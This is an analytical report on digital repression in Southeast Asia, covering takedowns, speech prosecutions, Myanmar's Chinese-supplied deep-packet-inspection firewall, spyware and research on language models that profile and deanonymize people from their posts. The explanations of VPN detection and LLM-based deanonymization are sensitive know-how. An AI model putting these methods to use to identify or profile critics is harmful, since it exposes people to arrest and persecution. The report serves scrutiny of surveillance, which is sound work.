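A government that dislikes a post can ask the platform to delete it or hide it from users in that country. It can also order internet providers to block the post, but encryption hides which page of Facebook a customer is reading, so a provider usually has to block the whole site or nothing. Blocking a popular site angers its users and costs money. Sriyai used a calculator from the non-profit Internet Society to estimate that blocking services for one day would cost Thailand about $2.4 million in lost output, and a complete shutdown would cost $8.9 million. This helps explain why most governments in the region prefer to monitor quietly, and why Myanmar, which is fighting a civil war, shuts down the internet far more often.

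Smaller websites are easier to block. In February 2022, Thailand's digital ministry blocked no112.org, which hosted a petition to repeal the lèse-majesté law. An appeal court upheld the order three years later. Even then, Freedom House found that only some providers blocked the site.

On 17 July 2026 the ministry issued a regulation that lets officials suspend or remove content in cases of "urgent necessity" if its spread would threaten national security, religion, the monarchy or good morals. The regulation specifically mentions content that mocks the royal family. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights and another legal group, iLaw, challenged it in court on 14 October. In *Burnishing loyalist-royalist credentials?* (2026), Political Prisoners in Thailand points out that it overlaps with earlier rules on removing content and asks why the ministry needed it. The ministry may have wanted to remove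 posts faster, since a post has usually reached most of its readers within a month.

Counts of takedown requests are a poor measure of how closely a government watches its critics. One request may cover a single post or several hundred links, and many concern gambling or fraud. A useful comparison would need the number of links, their subjects and the share each company refused to remove.

In Myanmar the authorities can also punish the person who wrote a post without going through the platform or sending anyone to make an arrest. The 2023 order directs the committee to work with other bodies to cut off the phone numbers of people it accuses and freeze their bank accounts. ARTICLE 19 notes that this requires no court order.

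Governments can also bury criticism under pro-government posts. In Indonesia, paid operators known as "buzzers" spread propaganda and disinformation, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Building resilience against hybrid threats in the era of authoritarian technology*. Vietnam uses soldiers for similar work. The army's Force 47 watches for criticism of the Communist Party and argues against it online, and in 2017 a general put its strength at more than 10,000. Sriyai considers disinformation cheaper than other kinds of digital repression, and found that the state was involved in it to some degree in every country she compared. Disinformation also avoids a trial, which could draw attention to the original post.

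### Prosecution from Phnom Penh to Kuala Lumpur

Cambodia relies heavily on arrests. The human rights group LICADHO documented 82 arrests over free expression in 2025, most often for social media posts, and 76 of those arrested were still in prison that December. At least 33 of the prisoners belonged to opposition parties. The most common charge, according to LICADHO's *2025* (2026), was incitement to commit a felony, which carries up to two years in prison. A court sentenced 20-year-old Oy Dyna to 18 months for a TikTok video about low rice prices and the economy. Prosecutors brought national security charges against ten people, and two journalists received 14 years each over a photograph taken with soldiers near the Thai border.

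By April 2026 Cambodia was holding 131 people for speech or activism, the most LICADHO had recorded, and in August it held 118, according to LICADHO's *Wrongfully Detained Prisoner Count Reaches Record High* (2026). The real number is probably higher, because the group publishes a case only if the prisoner or the family consents. Many of the recent arrests followed comments on the border conflict with Thailand, so the conflict may explain more of the increase than better monitoring does.

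Prison space limits this approach. The 19 prisons that LICADHO monitors were at 352 percent of capacity in June. An international rights group cited by LICADHO found that in recent years at least 140 activists and opposition members had, under pressure, publicly confessed and apologized to escape these conditions. Such apologies free prison space and warn those who hear them.

Malaysia's government is easier to vote out, and its best-documented recent case took place abroad. Its internet regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, pursued Murray Hunter, an Australian writer living in Thailand, for criminal defamation in the Thai courts. The case concerned four articles that Hunter published on Substack in April 2024, according to Thai Lawyers for Human Rights. Thai prosecutors indicted Hunter in November 2025 on charges carrying up to eight years in prison, and the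 commission settled in February 2026, almost two years after the articles appeared. Sriyai noted an improvement in Malaysia itself between 2022 and 2023, when fewer people were imprisoned or held before trial for what they did online.

Freedom House scored both the Philippines and Malaysia 61 out of 100 for internet freedom in 2023, and Indonesia 47. The Philippines' score had fallen four points in a year, mostly because of new limits on content. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues that Indonesia's revised cyber and speech laws give the state more power over dissent. It also mentions cyberattacks that have obstructed independent news outlets in the Philippines. In Papua, where Indonesia faces a separatist movement, police mostly use older charges. Papuans Behind Bars' *Quarterly Update October–December 2025* recorded 29 verdicts in the cases it follows, only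 one of them for online hate speech.

Vietnam prosecutes critics under laws written for a one-party state. Defend the Defenders' *Press Release, January 4, 2026* (2026) lists 72 activists charged with or convicted of anti-state propaganda and 59 charged with or convicted of "abusing democratic freedom".

The available totals measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the countries.

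| Country | People | Period | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 222 charged | July 2020 to June 2026 | Computer Crimes Act charges in political cases, reprinted by Political Prisoners in Thailand |
| Cambodia | 82 arrested | 2025 | Free expression, mostly on social media, from LICADHO |
| Vietnam | 131 charged or convicted | List of January 2026 | Two speech offences, online and offline, from Defend the Defenders |
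| Myanmar | 2,029 arrested | February 2021 to September 2026 | Online criticism of the coup or support for its opponents, from Radio Free Asia |

Myanmar's total leaves out arrests under the law the junta passed to protect its election. Totals for Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines would be hard to interpret because their defamation and cybercrime laws also cover private disputes.

### From five Facebook posts to a charge

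One Thai case shows how slowly a post can lead to a prosecution. In July 2022, Tiwagorn Withiton published five Facebook posts, which Sonthiya Sawasdee, a private citizen, reported to the police. According to Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, Tiwagorn learned of the resulting charges, under Section 112 and the Computer Crimes Act, only in September 2026, when he was already in prison.

Sonthiya did the searching for free. The police then had to link the account to Tiwagorn, and someone had to decide that the words could count as an insult to the monarchy. After the charge, trained people are needed for the prosecutor's decision whether to indict, a trial and perhaps two appeals. Search software would not have done any of this work. Whether it could have shortened the four-year gap depends on when Sonthiya found the posts. If he reported them soon after they appeared, the police had the file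 for years, and a faster search would have changed almost nothing. If he found them much later, software could have brought the charge forward by years.

Arrests and prosecutions can take a lot of work. In July 2026, police arrested someone in Chiang Mai, in northern Thailand, on a Section 112 charge and began taking them to a police station in Phatthalung, most of the length of the country away. Prachatai reported that lawyers did not yet know what the person was accused of doing. The courts also have a backlog, with at least 589 of the 1,347 political cases brought between July 2020 and June 2026 still pending at some stage.

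Parliament has since reduced the caseload with an amnesty for political cases, which took effect on 24 August 2026. Judges have begun striking out some of those still pending. The amnesty lets the state drop hundreds of protest cases, but it excludes Section 112, the charge that people fear most, which has produced some of the longest sentences. Appeal rulings had brought the total for Mongkol Thirakot, an activist who posted about the monarchy, to more than 54 years by September 2024. The Supreme Court later sentenced him to 46 years.

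### How few arrests are enough?

Very few people in Thailand or Myanmar are charged or arrested over a post, and most critics there have never been contacted by the police. Thailand charged 222 people under the Computer Crimes Act in political cases over six years, or roughly one in 320,000 of its population of about 71.7 million. In Myanmar, the police have arrested one person in 26,000 for online speech since the coup, if the state's register of 52 million people is about right.

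The threat still works on some people because the punishment is severe and it is hard to predict who will be punished. A student who sees a 20-year-old imprisoned for complaining about rice prices cannot tell which complaints are safe, and may stop complaining altogether. A man quoted in Burma News International's *Right to information and social media freedom still strictly restricted* said that people in Myanmar no longer share politically sensitive information on Facebook and discuss it only in person with those they trust. A government that can deter people this way with a few hundred cases gains less from software that finds a million more posts, unless it also wants to identify critics who stay quiet.

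Arrest figures cannot show how widely people censor themselves online. The Myanmar Internet Project counted at least 49 arrests over online criticism between November 2025 and January 2026, around the military's election. It counted at least 27 between August and October 2026, according to DVB. The police may have been less active after the election, or people may have learned to post less.

Human Rights Myanmar's *News Audience Suppression Under Myanmar's Digital Coup* (2026) used 12 billion data points from Facebook to try to measure the effect on news readers. The media outlets it studied published 18 percent more than before the coup. Their combined reach still fell from 4.7 billion to 2.4 billion views a month, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar junta’s digital crackdown cut independent news access by nearly half*. Fear of surveillance is one likely cause, but the military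 also cut off the internet and blocked sites, data became more expensive, and Facebook's algorithms affected what people saw.

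## Who supplies the surveillance systems, and on what terms?

Since the end of May 2024, Myanmar's military has used Chinese equipment to block apps that let people get around its censorship. A government that cannot build such equipment has to buy it, borrow money for it or accept it as a gift. The terms affect how soon the system works, who maintains it and whether a later government can remove it. China exports more surveillance AI than any other country, but suppliers from elsewhere won about three quarters of the known deals with autocracies and weak democracies.

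### Where the deals come from

That estimate rests on a database of international sales between 2008 and 2021, which Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (revised 2025). They first found 313 confirmed deals in the sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The economists then used software to search company websites and news reports for more, and research assistants checked the results. The final database contains 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. Chinese companies made 250 of the sales and American companies 215. For smart city systems alone, China had the most deals, with 158, and Germany came second, with 124.

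The database counts announcements, so it misses contracts that neither side announced, and it counts a single camera project the same as a national network. Beraja and colleagues could find a price for only about 5 percent of the deals. Among those, the median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million and the median contract from other countries $21.5 million. These prices do not show how much equipment each contract bought, so Chinese suppliers may still be cheaper.

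To test whether China specialises in surveillance or just exports a lot of advanced technology, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of goods linked to other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether any trade took place. After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, they found that a typical exporter other than China was about 36 percentage points less likely to sell surveillance AI to a given country than to sell it another frontier product, while China was about 12 points more likely. They use the difference, about 47 points, as their measure of China's comparative advantage in surveillance AI, which was larger than its advantage in any other frontier technology.

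This comparison sets customs statistics, which capture trade in goods whether or not the seller advertises it, against a database that includes surveillance deals only if someone publicises them. If Chinese companies publicise their foreign contracts more than others do, the 47 points overstate their lead. The economists suspected that American companies might hide sales to unpopular governments, so they repeated the comparison without the United States and got very similar results. But European and Israeli companies could have hidden such sales too.

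Strong democracies buy more surveillance AI than other countries do. The averages below cover the 100 largest economies, and subtraction gives the last row.

| Supplier | Deals per strong democracy | Deals per weak democracy or autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |

Strong democracies tend to be richer and buy more technology of every kind. After Beraja and colleagues controlled for economic size and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were about four percentage points less likely than strong democracies to import a given frontier product from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap almost disappeared. Autocracies are therefore especially keen importers of surveillance AI only relative to how little other technology they import. The pattern in China's exports is clearer. China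 was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy, while American sales showed no such difference.

### Buying in a year of unrest

The timing of purchases is a better guide to why governments want the systems. Beraja and colleagues took counts of unrest from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. Among autocracies and weak democracies, a rise of one standard deviation in unrest went with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year. The margin of error is wide enough that the lower end of the likely range is about zero. But they found no similar rise among strong democracies, or in purchases of American surveillance AI or other frontier technology.

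Imports did not rise before the unrest either, which Beraja and colleagues take as evidence that unrest causes the purchases. This is plausible, but a government rarely plans, negotiates and signs a contract for a city's cameras within a few months of a riot. Some of these deals were probably well advanced already, and the protests may only have sped up the signing. A ruler who is tightening control could also provoke protests and order cameras in the same year, without either causing the other. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which fits a broader effort to strengthen the state's coercive power. The study can't separate these explanations because unrest isn't randomly assigned to countries. GDELT's unrest categories also include investigations and expressions of disapproval, so a year with high recorded unrest may not have had street protests.

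The trade data are much weaker evidence of what the equipment achieved. Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline, but the economists suggest that a government's decision to tighten control may have caused both. Among the autocracies and weak democracies they studied, 1 of the 21 heavier importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter ones. If imports made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine. Elections also deteriorated where governments bought American systems during unrest, so the buyer's intentions may matter more than the seller's nationality, although the estimate for American systems is less precise.

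The study groups hybrid regimes with closed autocracies, so it cannot show whether a government that might lose an election buys surveillance systems differently from one that cannot. Its records also end in 2021, before today's frontier models were released and before Myanmar's military began testing its national firewall, which limits what they can show about Southeast Asia today.

### How Myanmar's firewall reads traffic

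The firewall uses deep packet inspection, which examines internet traffic as it passes through a network in order to block, classify or trace it. Data travel in small packets, each with an address and some contents. An ordinary router needs only the address, but an inspection device also examines the contents and the pattern of packets going back and forth. Most traffic is now encrypted, so the device usually cannot read the contents, but it can still detect where the packets are going, how large they are and when they were sent.

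Those clues are often enough to identify the app. A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, which hides which websites they visit. But many VPN services start each connection in a recognisable way. The device compares the opening packets with a library of known patterns, then allows, slows or blocks the connection, or records who made it.

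Myanmar's system comes from Geedge Networks, a private company founded on the Chinese island of Hainan in 2018. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's national internet filter. Geedge is small for a company that handles a whole country's traffic. Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta’s partners in digital surveillance and censorship* (2024) puts its 2021 revenue at $18.5 million, less than the median Chinese contract in the trade study.

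Outsiders know how the system works because more than 100,000 of Geedge's internal documents leaked in 2024. Journalists and human rights researchers spent almost a year going through them, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the leak, identified Geedge's contracts with the governments of Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, and one with a country it could not name.

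Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) used the documents to trace how traffic moves through a data centre in Yangon. The traffic arrives by optical fibre and passes through a device that taps the line and protects the connection if the inspection equipment fails. Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, then inspects the traffic and applies the blocking rules. Servers store and analyse the records. Officials at two command centres, in Yangon and Naypyidaw, can control the equipment over what appears to be a network isolated from the internet. A rule they set can apply to providers across the country.

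According to the documents, 13 telecoms companies house this equipment in 26 data centres across seven towns and cities. Justice For Myanmar, a covert activist group, says this gives the military access to the online activity of 33.4 million internet users. The system may reach the traffic of that many people, but the staff at two command centres could study only a tiny fraction of them. Software can apply a blocking rule to everyone at once, so the system is better suited to mass censorship than to following millions of individuals.

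The system can also follow individuals by linking traffic to a particular mobile subscriber and to the phone mast the handset is using, which gives a rough location in real time. Geedge also advertises that it can decrypt some traffic. But Tong and Cai (2025) wrote in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* that there was as yet no direct evidence that the technology had been used to target activists, journalists or dissidents. The VPN blocking is much better documented, because users across Myanmar ran into it and several independent groups confirmed it.

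### From a demonstration to a support contract

Nationwide blocking began almost two years after the first demonstration. In June 2022 Geedge's technicians inspected server rooms, installed test equipment at the state operator Myanma Posts and Telecommunications (MPT), and trained government engineers for two days. They presented 18 test cases and showed how to block VPNs. Justice For Myanmar found that in the following months the technicians blocked the paid services NordVPN and ProtonVPN and slowed down YouTube. They also demonstrated control of voice calls on the messaging app Viber, to meet the officials' requirements.

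The trial ended that November. The ministry drafted a contract in March 2023, teams surveyed the providers' sites at the end of the year, and the government's cyber security centre bought software licences in April 2024. The public noticed the blocking a month later. Geedge also supplied a list of 55 priority apps to block, including the encrypted messenger Signal. Even a military government with an experienced supplier needed time to install equipment inside 13 companies, several of them private. A hybrid regime might also have to hold a public tender, answer questions in parliament and defend lawsuits.

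The system still depended on the companies' technicians after the licences arrived. On 29 April 2024 the mobile operator Mytel had network trouble, and its engineers disconnected some links from the tapping device without warning. The system could no longer control the traffic on those links. Government staff went to Mytel's offices the next day to resolve the problem.

Geedge's offer included a three-year warranty at no extra charge, covering monthly software updates, visits by technicians and express delivery of spare parts. After that, the ministry was expected to buy a support package that included two Geedge engineers stationed in Myanmar. If the warranty started with the licences, it runs out in the spring of 2027.

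The firewall's price remains unknown. According to Tong and Cai, the leak contains little about prices or contract terms, and *Silk Road of Surveillance* gives no figure either. Without a price, nobody can calculate what the military pays per user or compare the firewall's cost with that of other ways of controlling the internet, such as shutting it down.

The supply chain also includes a local broker. Justice For Myanmar cites reports that a company in the Mascots Group, a private supplier to the military, arranged the firewall deal. A source also linked Mascots to a phone-tracking system from the Chinese state-owned company CEIEC. Justice For Myanmar described this system as proposed in 2024, but in 2025 it reported that CEIEC had supplied it. It does not explain what changed, so the sale of the tracking system is less certain than the firewall deal.

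### Who pays, and how hard is it to leave?

The Lancang-Mekong Integrated Law Enforcement and Security Cooperation Centre, a China-led body, paid for Phnom Penh's new police cameras and provided technical help. Agence Kampuchea Presse did not report the size of the grant. The gift means the interior ministry does not have to budget for the purchase, which legislators might question. Cambodia will still have to pay for electricity, repairs and the officers who watch the screens. If the centre expands the network as promised, the police will find it harder to switch to another supplier.

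Grants may not be the usual way countries acquire Chinese surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to import it. But they measured aid in general, so a small fund for policing could still have an effect that their data would not show.

With a vendor loan, the supplier or a bank in its home country covers the initial cost, and the buyer repays it over several years. The lender may require the buyer to use particular companies. In a hybrid regime, such a loan can outlast the government that signed it. If the opposition wins, it will owe the money even if it switches off the cameras, so it has a reason to keep them running.

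Maintenance can tie a buyer to its supplier even when there is no debt. VPN companies keep changing their software to avoid detection, so the signatures used to detect it soon go out of date. Geedge updates the underlying system remotely from China. Tong and Cai explain that it also keeps a shared database of VPN servers found in every country where it works, so a server exposed in Pakistan can go on the block list in Myanmar almost immediately. A government that left Geedge would keep the equipment in its data centres but lose the updates and the shared list. Its firewall would then get worse at blocking new services, although it might still block old ones for some time.

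Geedge has also made its customers less dependent on it for daily work. Local staff can use a simple interface to choose which VPNs to allow or block, without asking an engineer in China. This lets a government with few specialists run a sophisticated system and decide for itself what to censor.

Governments can sometimes replace even a well-established supplier. According to Global Voices, the Chinese company Geedge began work in Pakistan in 2023, after the Canadian company Sandvine had left. Pakistan went on to build a more centralised firewall. A government that fell out with China could likewise replace a Chinese supplier, provided another company was willing to sell.

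Myanmar is the only one of Geedge's four named customers in Southeast Asia, and the fifth customer remains unidentified. But Geedge appears interested in selling to a hybrid regime in the region. Tong and Cai found that it has advertised for staff willing to spend three to six months in countries including Malaysia. The advertisement does not show that the Malaysian government has bought or even considered the system.

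### Suppliers from Europe, Japan and Israel

Companies and investors from democracies also had a part in Myanmar's surveillance, and some of their products went into the firewall. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), the French defence group Thales confirmed that Geedge was a client but said that its product had nothing to do with the surveillance functions and that Geedge's software could run without it. Geedge also uses free open-source databases and data-processing tools, whose developers may not know where their work is used.

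Finance Uncovered's *Chinese technology capable of mass surveillance 'installed' by Myanmar internet company*, a joint investigation with Myanmar Now, reported evidence from several sources that Frontiir, one of Myanmar's largest internet providers, had installed Geedge's equipment. Frontiir denied having it. Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab both consider the denial false. The leaked documents include a diagram of the equipment in Frontiir's Yangon data centre, which is strong evidence that Geedge at least planned to install it there. British, Norwegian and Danish state development funds had put about $40 million into Frontiir since 2019. The British and Danish funds said they were discussing data security with the company.

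Japan's KDDI and Sumitomo have a joint operation with MPT, the first operator to install the system. In April 2025 they announced that they would limit their support for it, but they remained invested. In June 2026 campaigners were still urging them to end the partnership, according to Burma News International's *Civil society groups urge companies to cut ties with MPT*. Vietnam's defence ministry also has a stake in Mytel through a company it owns.

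The records of an ordinary phone company may have done more documented harm than the firewall. The Norwegian company Telenor ran a mobile network in Myanmar until it sold the business after the coup. According to Justice For Myanmar, documents obtained by the broadcaster NRK showed that Telenor had given the military traffic data on 1,300 customers or blocked their phones. The group links the data to the arrest of two pro-democracy activists, known as Jimmy and Phyo Zeyar Thaw, whom the military later executed. Telenor already kept these records to run its network and bill customers, so the military did not have to import anything to get them.

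Israeli companies sell tools for eavesdropping on particular people. In 2020, when Myanmar still had an elected government, MPT worked with Israel's Cognyte on a gateway that would let the military tap calls in real time. The capital's cameras were also ordered before the coup.

Spyware breaks into the phone itself, where messages are readable, and so gets around the encryption that defeats phone taps and deep packet inspection. A firewall can show that a student uses Signal, but not what she writes. The spyware's operator may also be able to switch on the phone's microphone or camera. In July 2022 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that Pegasus, spyware made by Israel's NSO Group, had infected the phones of at least 30 people connected with Thailand's pro-democracy movement. The infections took place in 2020 and 2021, during and after a wave of mass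 protests. NSO says it sells only to governments, but the researchers did not conclusively attribute the infections to a particular Thai agency.

The best evidence from Indonesia concerns sales. In 2024 Amnesty International traced spyware and other surveillance products to Indonesian companies and state agencies, including the national police. Some had come through brokers in Singapore, which made it hard to tell who had sold what to whom. Amnesty could not establish whom the buyers had watched. The Thai cases show how a hybrid regime can target its opponents with spyware that costs too much to use on everyone. Organisers talk mostly to one another, so a few dozen infected phones can expose the plans and contacts of a whole movement.

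## What can language models do for a surveillance agency, and who has used them?

An infected phone or a year of someone's Facebook posts can hold more text than a police officer has time to read. A language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, can go through it instead. It can sort posts by meaning, profile a person from hundreds of comments, suggest who is behind an anonymous account, and write monitoring software. Models that also process images can search video for a scene described in words. Researchers have tested profiling and identification in some detail, but mostly on users of American websites. The best information on state-linked use comes from OpenAI's reports on misuse of ChatGPT, and the monitoring cases in them concern China.

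### Sorting posts by meaning

Unlike a keyword search, a language model can work from a description, such as "posts encouraging people to gather". It can flag a post that says "see you all at the monument on Sunday", which contains no obvious keyword. To look for something else, an agency only has to rewrite the description. False positives remain a problem, as they do with cameras. If a model wrongly flags 1 percent of a million harmless posts, officers have 10,000 to discard.

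*BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models label 600 Burmese texts as positive, negative or neutral, and 400 as hateful or clean. Native speakers checked the labels. The hate speech texts retain the distorted spellings that writers use to get past filters, so this part of the test comes close to coded speech.

Commercial models scored between 40 and 51 for sentiment, on a scale where guessing would score about zero. This means they classified roughly 60 to 67 percent of texts correctly, which is too low for an arrest list but could still show which province is getting angrier. The hate speech results are hard to use because their column appears to contain an average of other scores. Hate speech is also a poor proxy for dissent, since people can politely invite others to a march, and a furious post may be no threat to the government.

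### Which of the region's languages can models read?

*DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared models in 12 Southeast Asian languages on mathematics, science, reading comprehension, summarising and translation. Reading comprehension is the closest of these to a surveillance officer's work. The model reads a passage and must copy out the words that answer a question. It is scored out of 100 on how much its answer overlaps with the correct one.

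| Model | English | Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Filipino | Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Malay and four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (commercial) | 87.9 | 85.2 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (commercial) | 87.1 | 84.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open-weight) | 85.5 | 79.9 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (open-weight, small) | 71.9 | 48.5 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight, small) | 71.1 | 62.9 | 37.2 |

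The best commercial models read Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Filipino almost as well as English. Burmese, Khmer and Lao scored lowest. The last column probably understates how well models read Malay, which uses the Latin alphabet. Small open-weight models, which are the easiest for an agency to run on its own computers, lose about half their score in the last column.

In Burmese and Khmer, four of the five models that Han and colleagues checked often gave answers that did not appear in the passage they were given. Some of these answers were harmless, because the model had only changed Burmese or Khmer numerals into Western ones, but an invented quotation in a police file could put someone in prison. Models also confuse related languages. *Lawas* means "week" in Ilocano and "body" in Cebuano, both spoken in the Philippines, and some models answered Ilocano questions about weeks as if they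 were about health.

DeepSEA uses professional translations of existing tests, so it shows little about slang, nicknames or coded speech. The Burmese benchmark keeps evasive spellings but covers only standard Burmese, not dialects such as Rakhine. A model may guess from context what a new nickname means, but neither benchmark measures how often it guesses correctly in Thai, Khmer, Vietnamese, Malay, Indonesian or Tagalog.

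These weaknesses may not last. OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 52 overall on the Burmese tests, and GPT-5, released nine months later, scored 66. Aung and colleagues found the best commercial model almost 18 points ahead of the best open-weight one, but that comparison excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Among the reasoning models they tested, an open-weight version of Qwen 3 scored 66, level with GPT-5 and six points behind the leader. Police also benefit when developers improve their models' Burmese and Khmer for ordinary customers.

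### From hundreds of posts to a profile

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoProfiler, a system that divides a profiler's work into four roles. A planner chooses the next step, a collector fetches posts in batches of ten, an extractor looks for personal details, and a summariser compares new details with earlier ones and resolves contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts remain. In one illustration, a user reveals his height by worrying about fitting into a small sports car.

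The researchers tested the system on 220 Twitter users, after masking the names of people, places and organisations in their tweets. Depending on the model and the group of users, 82 to 91 percent of the inferred details were correct. The researchers checked the details about academics and doctoral students by hand but used GPT-4 to check those about public figures, so the results for public figures are less certain. GPT-4 took about 30 seconds to produce a profile, while a person took about an hour. Llama 3, which an agency can run on its own computers, was only a few percentage points less accurate than GPT-4.

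AutoProfiler produced about 86 details per person for the chosen Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments. If 10 percent of those details were wrong, each profile would contain eight or nine false statements. An officer looking for leads might accept that many errors, but a prosecutor should not.

AutoProfiler read posts from one platform at a time. A police file would also include phone records, travel bookings and informers' reports, with the same name spelled differently across them. According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), most research on profiling automates the inference but leaves people to prepare the data and decide what to look for. AutoProfiler also depends on people posting a lot, so it would work poorly on critics in Myanmar who now talk about politics only in person.

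### Who is behind an anonymous account?

Police who know an account's phone number can look it up in a SIM register. Without the number, they have to rely on what the account's posts reveal. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their posts, using 338 members of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each member's posts to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67 percent. About 10 percent of the names it gave were wrong, and in the remaining cases it gave no name.

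These people were easy targets because they had never tried to hide. A second experiment tested the method at scale by matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model summarised each account, and software picked the 100 summaries most similar to each profile. One model then chose the most likely match, and a stronger one checked it and gave a confidence score. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99 percent of the proposed matches were correct, the system found 45 percent of the people, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical method.

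The system did much worse when it had less information about a user. In a third test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film comments into two sets and used the system to match them. With 90 percent of its matches correct, it found only 8.5 percent of users. It found 3 percent of users who had mentioned just one film in both sets and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. An activist who posts every day for years is therefore much easier to identify than someone who opens an account to post one complaint.

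In most of these tests, every person had a match waiting to be found. A real agency would often search for people who are not in its records at all. Lermen and colleagues show how this affects precision, the share of proposed names that are correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi M + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here π is the share of accounts whose owners are in the records. Among these accounts, the system names the correct owner for a share T and the wrong person for a share M. Among the other accounts, it still gives a name for a share F. Suppose T is 50 percent, and M and F are both 5 percent. Then 91 percent of the names it gives are correct if every owner is in the records, but only 50 percent are correct if one owner in ten is.

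An agency can reduce these mistakes by acting only on the most confident matches, but it would then miss most of its targets. Lermen and colleagues found that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could find about 9 percent of the people who could be found, with 90 percent of its answers correct. Acting on less confident matches would lead the agency to accuse many innocent people.

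Open-weight models can identify people from text too. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people and asked 15 model configurations to name the person behind each one. The five best each named 47 to 48 percent correctly, and two of those, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, are open-weight. Instructing models to protect privacy cut the success rate on a smaller sample from 75 to 22 percent. But in 37 percent of the replies that withheld the name, the model had already found it in its searches.

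Language models add most where a government has plenty of posts but no tidy database, because older software can already do a fair amount with neat data. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents match anonymous Netflix film ratings to known people using very few ratings (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*). The agents identified 79 percent, compared with 56 percent for a classical method. The gain was far larger on Hacker News, where the classical method could do almost nothing with ordinary writing.

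A Cambodian garment worker probably has a much smaller public record than an American programmer, so a web search is less useful for identifying her. But her government has records that the researchers lacked. If a model infers an anonymous critic's town, age and job, officials could use a population register to narrow the suspects to a few households.

### What Chinese users asked ChatGPT to do

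OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes reports on accounts it has banned for misuse. In the monitoring cases from October 2025 and June 2026, users asked only for designs, proposals and research. The cases from February 2025 and February 2026 also involve other companies' models that users ran or planned to run on their own machines. None of the reports measures how accurate the resulting tools were.

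OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (February 2025) describes a group of accounts that probably originated in China. Their users wrote sales pitches for a tool that was supposed to collect posts from platforms including X, Facebook and Telegram and find calls for protests about human rights in China. The users claimed to have sent the findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. They also looked up politicians and officials in several countries, including Cambodia.

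One account used ChatGPT to correct the tool's code. The code mostly specified Llama 3.1 8B, the small open-weight model in the table above, for analysing the posts, so OpenAI would not have seen the monitoring itself. The company could not tell whether anyone had used the tool. The tool would have worked poorly in Myanmar, because Llama 3.1 8B scored about 8 out of 100 overall on the Burmese tests.

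OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes the October cases. One user asked ChatGPT for project plans for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Neither used ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that either system existed. The full report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes the uses as apparently individual rather than institutional.

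The February 2026 case offers stronger evidence of institutional use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. This user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to the reports, 300 operators worked on these operations in a single province, and teams there had experimented with the open-weight language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images.

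OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had run these models, but it matched several of the user's other claims to online activity, which makes the account more believable. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the future Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi, and the operators apparently went ahead without its help. The reports also describe AI helping with monitoring, profiling and translation alongside hundreds of staff. At least in this case, the agency seems to have added models to a large workforce without replacing it.

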